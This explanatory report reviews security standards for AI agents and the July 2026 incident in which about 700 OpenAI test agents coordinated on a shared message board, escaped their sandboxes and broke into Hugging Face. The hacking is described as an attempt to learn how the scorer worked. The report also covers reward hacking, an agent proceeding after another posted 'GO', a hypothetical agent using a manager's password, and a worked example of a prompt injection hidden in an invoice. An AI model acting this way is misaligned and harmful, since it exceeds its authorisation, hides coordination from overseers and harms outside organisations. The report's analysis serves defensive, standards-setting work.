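# Industry Consortium Security Standards and the Deployment of Frontier AI Agents

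## What is a consortium security standard, and what must it protect in an AI agent?

A consortium security standard is a set of security requirements that a group of companies or other members writes for itself and for anyone else who chooses to adopt it. It is not a law, and it doesn't need approval from a formal standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One long-running example is the card companies' rules for shops that handle card numbers. Several groups are now writing such standards for AI agents, and the largest AI developers are planning a standards body of their own. An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and permissions and takes actions over many steps with little human direction. It might answer a company's email, change its software or pay its bills.

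It is unclear whether consortium standards will make AI agents more secure. A standard can lead companies to adopt practices they would not otherwise have adopted, or it can codify as requirements what the companies that wrote it already do. Codification may still help if it brings slower companies up to the same level, but it does little for the security of the companies that wrote the standard. Telling the two apart requires knowing what kind of document a standard is, who checks it, and what can go wrong in an agent.

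### Four kinds of document

People use the word "standard" loosely, and the official definition is loose too. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) quotes the definition shared by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission of a standard as a consensus document that provides "rules, guidelines, or characteristics" for repeated use. That definition covers at least four quite different things, and a company announcing a new agent security standard may mean any of them. The last column gives an invented sentence of each kind.

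| Kind of document | What it does | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Gives advice | "Organisations should consider limiting the systems that an agent can reach." |
| Technical protocol | Lets products from different makers work together | "A request to a tool has three fields: the tool's name, the inputs and a session number." |
| Requirements standard | Sets conditions that a company meets or fails | "Every agent shall have its own account, and the company shall close the account within 24 hours of retiring the agent." |
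| Certification scheme | Lays down who checks, how often, and what follows a failure | "An accredited auditor shall test a sample of agents each year and withdraw the certificate if any of them fails." |

Only a requirements standard or a certification scheme sets criteria that a company can fail to meet. Of the rest, protocols are the easiest to mistake for security. Two agents can follow a protocol perfectly while one requests a file it shouldn't read and the other sends it, because the protocol specifies how to make a request, not whether to grant it.

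Requirements also differ in whether they specify performance or design, which Carnahan and Phelps explain with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a way to test it. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel however well it works. For an agent, "run it in a virtual machine" is a design requirement, while "testers who spend a week trying shall not get it to contact an unapproved address" is a performance requirement. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible. But somebody has to devise a good test first, whereas a design requirement needs only a description of something a company has already built. Standards writers who are short of time will probably choose design requirements for that reason.

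### Consortia, formal bodies and government agencies

A consortium makes its own rules about who may join and how it decides. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has companies among its members, as a consortium does, but European law recognises it as a body that can write official European standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, though it often leaves the writing to industry. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The first of the initiative's three pillars is to help industry lead the development of agent standards, according to *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards writers in the United States.

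Formal bodies and consortia differ mainly in procedure. Formal bodies generally commit to openness, a balance of interests, consensus and a right of appeal. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces those commitments to antitrust law, trade law, public procurement rules and the bodies' own norms. The US government gives weight to them. In its revised *Circular A-119* (2016), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs federal agencies to prefer standards from voluntary consensus bodies over rules the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

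Consortia skip some of this. Updegrove (2014), a lawyer who had represented more than 100 standards groups, most of them consortia, told OMB in *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* that virtually all consortia charge a fee to take part, that few have a formal appeals process and that they rarely require anything near unanimity. This makes them faster. They appeared in the early 1980s partly because formal bodies, which had to answer every objection in writing, were too slow for the computer industry. Consortia also usually give their standards away, while formal bodies often sell theirs.

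Updegrove was arguing his clients' case, so his concessions are more useful than his account of the benefits, which deserves some skepticism. Under ANSI's historical test for balance, no single interest group may make up more than a third of a committee that writes safety-related standards. Updegrove granted that such criteria may make good sense for health and safety, but saw little point in seating non-technical people on a technical consortium's working group. A security standard for agents that can move money or break into another firm's computers does not fit neatly into either the safety category or the purely technical one.

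A consortium's procedures can also affect its legal liability. A 2004 US statute shields standards bodies from the harshest form of antitrust liability, in which a court condemns conduct without weighing its effects, but only if they have formal procedures. When the product-testing firm NSS Labs sued a security industry consortium, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, the consortium claimed this protection. The US Department of Justice intervened to argue that the court could not assume the consortium qualified (Contreras, 2019).

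### Who checks

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, a process or an organisation meets a standard. The usual way to sort it, which NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* follows, is by who does the checking:

- In first-party assessment the supplier checks itself and issues a declaration.
- In second-party assessment the buyer checks, as a bank might test a vendor's agent before letting it near customer accounts.
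- In third-party assessment an independent organisation with no stake in the sale does the work. If it then attests that the product meets the standard, that is certification.

Governments have a separate role where regulation requires a check.

Self-declaration is cheap, and Carnahan and Phelps describe it as suited to cases where failure does little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. ANSI points to independent testing where the risks of non-compliance are high. However, NIST reminds software suppliers that a third-party assessor has a financial interest in the assessment itself. The standard remedy is accreditation, in which another body checks the assessor.

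A product certificate covers the product itself, while a management system certificate, such as one under ISO 27001 for information security, covers a company's policies and whether it follows them. An auditor can issue a management system certificate without trying to attack any of the company's agents.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce text. Developers wrap the model in ordinary software, called the harness, which gives it a list of tools for tasks such as reading an email, running a program or querying a database. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle can repeat for a long time. In a statement quoted in CDO Magazine, NIST describes agents that work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage calendars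 and shop.

Most tools need credentials, such as passwords, keys or digital tokens, that show another system who is asking and what they may do. Memory is usually stored as text notes from earlier work, which the harness feeds back into the model. Messages from other agents also reach the model as text.

Many of an AI agent's security problems arise because the user's instruction, a stranger's email, an old note and another agent's request all reach the model as text. Developers train models to tell which parts carry authority, but the models still make mistakes.

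### An office agent pays the bills

In a hypothetical example, a furniture maker's accounts department asks an agent to pay the month's suppliers. The furniture maker is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent into use, whether or not it built the model.

The agent logs in to the email and banking systems as Maria, one of the accountants. This is a failure of identity, because the bank can't tell Maria from the agent, and nobody can shut the agent out without shutting Maria out too. The login also gives the agent excessive permissions. The agent only needs to read one mail folder and prepare payments for someone to approve, but Maria's account can read every mailbox in the department, add new payees and release payments of any size.

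The agent opens an invoice for €8,400 from a timber supplier. In a line hidden from human readers, an attacker claims that the supplier's bank details have changed and tells the agent to update them without asking. If the model treats that line as an instruction rather than as part of the document, the prompt injection has succeeded. The damage depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent could only prepare payments, Maria would have had a chance to spot the new account number.

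Another invoice is a blurry scan, so the agent writes a short program to read it and runs the program on a machine that can also reach the payroll server and the open internet. Containment, the technical limits on which systems, files and networks an agent can reach, is weak here, although it causes no harm this time. Next, the agent calls an outside currency converter that worked properly last month. An attacker has since taken over the converter, and this compromised tool now copies whatever data it receives. Finally, the agent saves the false bank details to memory, where they will misdirect next month's payment too, and sends them to a second agent that handles stock orders.

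Three weeks later the timber supplier rings to ask for its money. The company's logs show a payment from Maria's account, but not which file the agent read before it changed the details or which tools it called. So nobody can tell whether Maria, the agent or a thief made the change, or what other data left the company's systems that day.

### Attacks on an agent and harmful actions by one

Outsiders did the harm at the furniture maker, by planting a line in an invoice and taking over the currency converter. The agent can also cause harm without them. Suppose the accounts department tells it to clear every invoice by five o'clock, but one invoice needs approval from a manager who is on holiday. The agent finds the manager's password in a shared folder, logs in and approves the invoice itself. There was no injected prompt for a filter to detect, and every tool was genuine.

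Narrow permissions, containment and full logs limit the damage whether the agent is attacked or causes harm itself. Screening incoming text and vetting the makers of tools help only against attacks on the agent. Training a model to stay within its task and watching for signs that it has strayed mostly address harm by the agent. A standard may cover only one of these risks. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not ensure that the pot is electrically safe. Computer security developed around keeping intruders out, so a standard is more likely to omit harm by the agent.

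### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of harm by agents so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. It was running the agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a shared internal package server that could reach the internet.

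Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages on the package server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI for METR, which evaluates AI models. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some others read the board and declined to join. One agent paused over whether the attack was authorised, then continued after another posted "GO".

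OpenAI (2026) at first reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead interpret the evidence as showing that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

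Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself but did not know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after an alert the day before, when agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. METR has documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

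Several of the furniture maker's weaknesses also appear in OpenAI's account. Many research workloads shared a single credential for the package server. Network controls blocked direct access to the internet, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in that server and could get out through it. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on these tests. It had also left off the filters that restrain its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

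People also missed signals. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the routes it knew of. It resumed testing on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

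OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the estimate comes from the company that failed to run the monitors, and it concerns them as they stood after the incident. Greenblatt (2026) states in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the independent investigators' scope. So the public has only OpenAI's own account of why nothing stopped the agents, though it has a third-party account of what they did. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges the company also withheld details from the state's investigators.

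*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center commentary for security professionals, argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, to isolate whatever runs code and to watch the credentials. A security standard can require both. But according to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) as of security. OpenAI found that training had at times rewarded the models for cheating. It is much harder to write a testable requirement that a model will give up on an impossible task.

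A standard must also define which agents it covers, which may be the more awkward problem for its drafters. OpenAI already had many of the right safeguards. In a test after the incident, running the model with the software and instructions from OpenAI's public products cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI applied those protections to its customers' agents but not to this experiment. An auditor who checked only the customers' agents in July 2026 could have found the safeguards in place in the same week that 700 other agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

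## Which industry groups are writing security standards for AI agents, and what do they require?

Few of the groups now writing about agent security have published requirements that a company could be tested against. Most of their documents are advice, protocols or plans for sharing information, even where the announcement uses the word "standard".

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFE

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open tools, on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Salesforce and Hugging Face were among the founders. Hugging Face had good reason to join. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that it had tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open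 model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A week after the launch, the alliance had more than 120 members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On 2 September, Nvidia handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* says the move was meant to stop a single vendor from steering the alliance.

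The alliance's main proposal on agents is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* describes SAFE as an exchange that collects reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, informs the affected parties and turns recurring failures into shared controls. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, also treats it as a scheme for sharing information. Press accounts differ on what SAFE is, partly because NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* introduced it as "a proposed set of guidelines". Those guidelines are the rules for reporting to the exchange. SAFE therefore doesn't require agents to meet any level of security, though it may recommend controls later.

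SAFE is also only a draft. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August, and the alliance's website still listed it as a request for comments after the September handover.

Under the draft, members would report any case in which an AI system enters another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. Honest mistakes would count too. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the line "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." The drafters may have had Anthropic in mind, which disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left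 connected to the internet.

Cybersecurity Dive and Axios report these deadlines:

- 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- four business days to send SAFE a confidential first report
- 30 days to publish a preliminary account, where security and legal limits allow
- 90 days to give an update on repairs

Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. This is probably the most useful part of the draft, because a company can only preserve records it has already made. The furniture maker would have had to start keeping fuller logs to comply. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder when he described the plan to Axios.

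SAFE gives companies less incentive to report than its model, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, gives pilots. The NASA system collects confidential reports of flying mistakes, and pilots who report get some protection from the regulator's penalties. SAFE has no safe harbour, a legal rule that would shield companies that report, and the Linux Foundation describes it as a project for learning rather than enforcement. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence that companies are willing to report, because the labs behind the summer's best-known incidents are outside the alliance.

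Still, an exchange might collect information that existing systems miss. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails to cross it. He added that ordinary vulnerability reporting is designed for flaws that someone can patch, and there is often no patch for an agent's bad decision.

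### TRACE and the Coalition for Secure AI

SAFE deals with records after an incident, while TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) specifies how to produce trustworthy records in the first place. OPAQUE, a security company, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) describes TRACE's central document, the Trust Record, which lists the model that ran, the environment it ran in, the class of data involved and the rules that were supposed to apply.

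TRACE relies on hardware to record all that, because a company could falsify a log it wrote by hand. In the usual form of this technique, a processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the software can't read. An outsider with the matching public key can then check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. TRACE combines six existing standards for tasks like these rather than inventing new methods.

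The signature proves which rules were in force, but not whether they were adequate. If the furniture maker had used TRACE, it might have had an unforgeable record showing that its agent was allowed to release payments of any size. Decipher reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software library in ten weeks. That shows interest, but it is weak evidence of how widely the library is used, because automated systems often download the same library many times.

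The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) now does the technical work on TRACE. It is an older group, founded in July 2024 and hosted by the standards consortium OASIS Open. Its founders include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. CoSAI mostly publishes guidance. Under its 2025 principles for agents, people should remain accountable for an agent, the agent's powers should be limited, and others should be able to verify what it did. These aims are sensible, but an auditor could not fail a company on them as written.

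CoSAI members decide by consensus and voting. The rules for one of its code repositories give reviewers three business days to respond and mention "lazy consensus", under which silence generally counts as agreement. Updegrove praised consortia for this kind of speed. These rules also favour companies that can pay someone to watch the repository.

### Rules for connections and payments

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for an agent to call outside tools. Anthropic released it in 2024, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation project. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are top-tier members of the foundation, according to PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI*. The protocol's maintainers decide on changes to it.

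MCP's authorisation rules use OAuth, a widely used system in which a user gives a program a limited digital token instead of a password. In the November 2025 version, a server must check that a token was issued for that server, and it must not pass the token on to another service. These rules would have helped the furniture maker. If an attacker had taken over the currency converter and stolen the token that the agent had sent it, the bank would have had to refuse that token. However, authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server with no access control can still comply with the protocol.

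Payments raise a different problem, because a bank also needs to know whether the customer asked for the purchase. The FIDO Alliance, the consortium behind the passkeys that replace passwords, is working on this for agents. Google published one design in September 2025, the Agent Payments Protocol, in which the customer signs a digital "mandate" stating what the agent may buy. A shop or bank can check the signature later. The approach works best when the customer's instruction is narrow, because a signed mandate to "pay this month's suppliers" would have covered the thief's invoice too.

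### Risk lists and certificates

OWASP, a nonprofit whose volunteers publish widely used lists of software flaws, released a list of the top ten security risks for AI agents in December 2025. The risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, poisoned memory and "rogue agents", which together cover most of what went wrong at the furniture maker. OWASP recommends defences for each risk but does not certify anyone. The list is useful for spotting missing safeguards but of little use for proving that existing ones work.

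The Cloud Security Alliance, a membership nonprofit, comes closer to an auditable standard. Its AI Controls Matrix, published in July 2025, has 243 control objectives for AI systems in general, and companies can assess themselves against it or bring in an outside assessor. For agents, it has also published MAESTRO, a method for working out how an attacker might get in. On the alliance's *AI Safety Working Group* page, OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, endorses the alliance's guidelines.

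AIUC-1 is the clearest example of a certification scheme written for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, so it isn't strictly a consortium standard, although outside experts contribute. An independent auditor checks the company's controls, and testers attack the agent. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months. Repeated attacks suit agents better than an annual paperwork review because a model update can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. The link to insurance creates conflicting incentives, since an insurer loses money when certified agents fail but gains customers when more agents pass.

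| Effort | Who decides | Date and status | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's agent principles | Member companies | 2025, guidance | Accountable people, bounded powers, verifiable actions | Nobody |
| SAFE | Open Secure AI Alliance, under the Linux Foundation | August 2026, draft | A first report in four business days; preserved tool calls and permissions | No enforcement planned |
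| TRACE | Linux Foundation project, with technical work in CoSAI | August 2026, in development | A signed record of the model, environment, data class and rules | Anyone who can verify the signature |
| MCP authorisation | The protocol's maintainers | November 2025 version, in use | Refuse tokens meant for another server; never pass tokens on | Developers themselves |
| FIDO's agent payments work | Member companies | In development | Proof that a customer authorised a purchase | Not yet settled |
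| OWASP's agent top ten | Volunteers | December 2025, guidance | Attention to ten risks, with suggested defences | Nobody |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | The alliance's working groups | July 2025, in use | 243 control objectives | The company or an outside assessor |
| AIUC-1 | One company, with outside contributors | 2025, in use | Security controls; attack tests every three months | An independent auditor |

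Okta, an identity company that contributes to the Open Secure AI Alliance, also leads a separate group, the Blueprint Alliance. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation set up the Appia Foundation to write testing criteria that auditors could use across AI products (Linux Foundation, 2026). Several of the older groups, including CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance, have met under the name MOSAIC to coordinate what they regard as a fragmented field. They agreed to stay fully independent and to avoid creating more committees.

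### NIST's initiative and the October practices

The US government mostly wants industry to write these standards. NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, help remove barriers to open protocols, and research agent identity and security testing. Any resulting guidelines are voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

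NIST has moved furthest on agent identity. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine logs that trace each action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who gave it permission. At the furniture maker, such logs would have distinguished Maria's actions from the agent's. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By late October, NIST had published the second post in a blog series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

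The NIST centre behind the initiative began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason for the latest change is a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Researchers normally use that word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but in the centre's recent documents an "SI agent" is simply an AI agent. CAISSI's tasks include testing models under voluntary agreements and helping industry write voluntary standards, but it is not a regulator (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

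In October the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), the centre's most specific guidance on agents so far. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and states only that they "may also apply" to deployers.

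Much of the agencies' advice on technical controls closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, though that advice doesn't mention it. The agencies recommend single-use machines and limits on communication between agents. OpenAI's agents had shared a package server and used it as a message board. The agencies also recommend sending network traffic through a monitored gateway and designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They advise running drills, defining near misses and working with outside auditors. Guidance for training and testing covers experiments like OpenAI's, which a standard for customer products would miss.

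The practices centre on what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The agencies exclude prompt injection because they count an attacker's planted text as an instruction. An agent that uses a manager's password to clear an invoice, without being told to, has therefore caused a control incident, but following a hidden line in the invoice would not count as one. The distinction is reasonable for finding causes, but a company that used the October practices alone would be preparing for only one of the two risks. OWASP's list or AIUC-1 would be a better guide to prompt injection.

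*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarised the practices in October. On 3 December, TechRadar ran an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), which almost certainly refers to the same document. It argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. This seems partly right. The agencies do tell operators to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. However, all of this depends on somebody knowing whose agent was involved, and Hugging Face did not know this at first.

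NIST describes a newer draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, as a set of practices for evaluating "SI-driven uplift", which generally means the extra ability a model gives a person. The draft is easy to confuse with this guidance, but it is not a security standard for agents.

### One need, worded three ways

Almost everyone who writes about agent security agrees that an agent should have only the permissions it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. A standard's wording determines whether anyone can check that an agent complies.

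NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to limit an agent's access "to what is necessary to perform intended tasks". An auditor at the furniture maker would first have to ask what the intended task was. If the company answers that the agent handles supplier payments from start to finish, then Maria's whole login is arguably necessary, including the power to add payees. The auditor could call this access unwise but would struggle to fail the company for it. The agencies give more concrete advice about networks. They recommend a strict allowlist, which blocks every address that hasn't been approved, and a tester can check this by trying to reach an unapproved address. However, the advice applies only "where possible", and OpenAI's agents escaped through a server they were supposed to use.

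Under MCP's November 2025 rules, an agent's software *should* request only the permissions it needs, and a server *must* refuse a token meant for another server. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, which a company may ignore, and "must" marks a requirement. An auditor can easily test the requirement by sending a server the wrong token and checking whether the server accepts it. But this test can't show whether an agent has permissions it shouldn't have, such as permission to add payees, and the rules only recommend limiting those.

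TRACE produces a signed record of the tools an agent used and the rules that applied to it. An auditor can verify the signature and check the tool calls against the rules, which is far better than trusting the company's word. However, the company still writes the rules and can make them so permissive that the agent easily complies.

A testable version for the furniture maker might read: "An agent that prepares payments shall not be able to release a payment or add a payee, and the auditor shall attempt both with the agent's credentials." That is too specific for a standard that must also cover hospitals and software firms. A general version could require each company to list every permission an agent holds, with a reason for each, and have a tester attempt a sample of the actions those permissions don't cover. There would still be some room to dispute the reasons, but the company would have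 to give them.

Tools for setting such limits already exist. Amazon has contributed Cedar, a language for writing access rules that software enforces, to the Open Secure AI Alliance. Red Hat has a project that maps written policies to what an agent may do while it runs. Nvidia's OpenShell restricts what an agent can access. Requiring such tools would probably codify what the alliance's members already build, but it could still mean big changes for deployers that give their agents an employee's login.

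### Where the frontier labs are members

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, and all four helped found CoSAI or joined at its launch. All four also take part in Akrites, an effort to find and fix flaws in important open-source software that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June. The Linux Foundation named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as supporters of Appia, but not Anthropic. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are members of the Open Secure AI Alliance (The Stack, *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*), but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members when the alliance published SAFE.

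Three of the largest labs have joined groups that write protocols, give advice and repair other people's software, but not the alliance that would ask them to report break-ins by their own agents. They may have stayed out for reasons other than the reporting requirement. The alliance campaigns for open models, which compete with the labs' products, and the labs are planning their own standards body. SAFE's deadlines would not currently bind the company whose agents attacked one of SAFE's authors.

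### Weaknesses that the documents leave open

The most serious gap in the standards concerns the model's own behavior. There seems to be no agreed limit on how often an agent may obey a planted instruction or go beyond its task and still pass. Nobody has settled on a standard test for this either, and designing one would be hard. The result depends on the attackers' skill and how long they try, and a model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use.

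The efforts in the table also don't appear to require developers to check whether their training rewards cheating, or to show an outsider that they have checked. OpenAI found such rewards in its own training, and no permission setting would fix them. The October practices ask operators to give agents clear instructions about the scope of a task, which helps when an agent misunderstands its limits, but much less when it has learned that crossing them is rewarded.

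## What have the frontier labs agreed among themselves, and who would enforce it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out of the alliance behind SAFE, but they have since signed a joint promise at the White House and are planning their own standards body. The promise has a published text and, since December, some dates, while the standards body has a provisional name and a list of intended functions. Neither gives anyone outside a company a clear power to punish that company.

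### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which build models and rent out the computers that many agents run on, did not sign.

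The text fits on one page, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it deliberately light-touch. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
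2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that problems get fixed.

This looks a lot like how large companies handle their accounts. Finance staff keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits them and a board committee receives the reports. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. Under the Joint Commitment, the outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do, much as it writes its own rules under TRACE.

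Board oversight will also be stronger at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can remove the directors who are supposed to oversee the company's controls.

### The clause on entering other systems

One clause in the first layer applies directly to agents: companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The signatories had recently dealt with such incidents. Anthropic had by then reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

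Taken literally, the clause is very strict. It requires a result, whereas the White House's earlier voluntary commitments, in *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), only asked companies to consider matters such as tool use when testing their models. It is also broader than the October practices from NIST and the security agencies, which exclude prompt injection. An agent that follows a hidden instruction in an invoice and changes a supplier's bank details has arguably accessed the bank's system in an unintended way, regardless of who planted the instruction.

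But no company can guarantee that a model will never do this, so somebody has to decide how much failure is acceptable. The accord doesn't set a threshold, specify a test or name anyone to judge the results. Its wording on monitoring refers to "training and deployment" but doesn't mention testing, which is what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing. A reasonable reader would assume testing is included, but OpenAI's monitors were off during that kind of work, and a requirement written for auditors would have named it.

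The accord seems largely to codify existing practice. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, including guardrails against cyberattacks, though these guardrails don't always work. Any added effect would probably come from the audits and board committees at companies that had neither, or from extending existing controls to internal experiments. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open.

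### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. Those were set after meetings with the Super Intelligence Force, a new government task force that Trump announced on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its heads. An incident at Anthropic prompted the group's first "action". A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a model under test had submitted visa applications.

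By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and had told the labs to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on a White House statement. SpaceX is listed in place of xAI, which it now owns.

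| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
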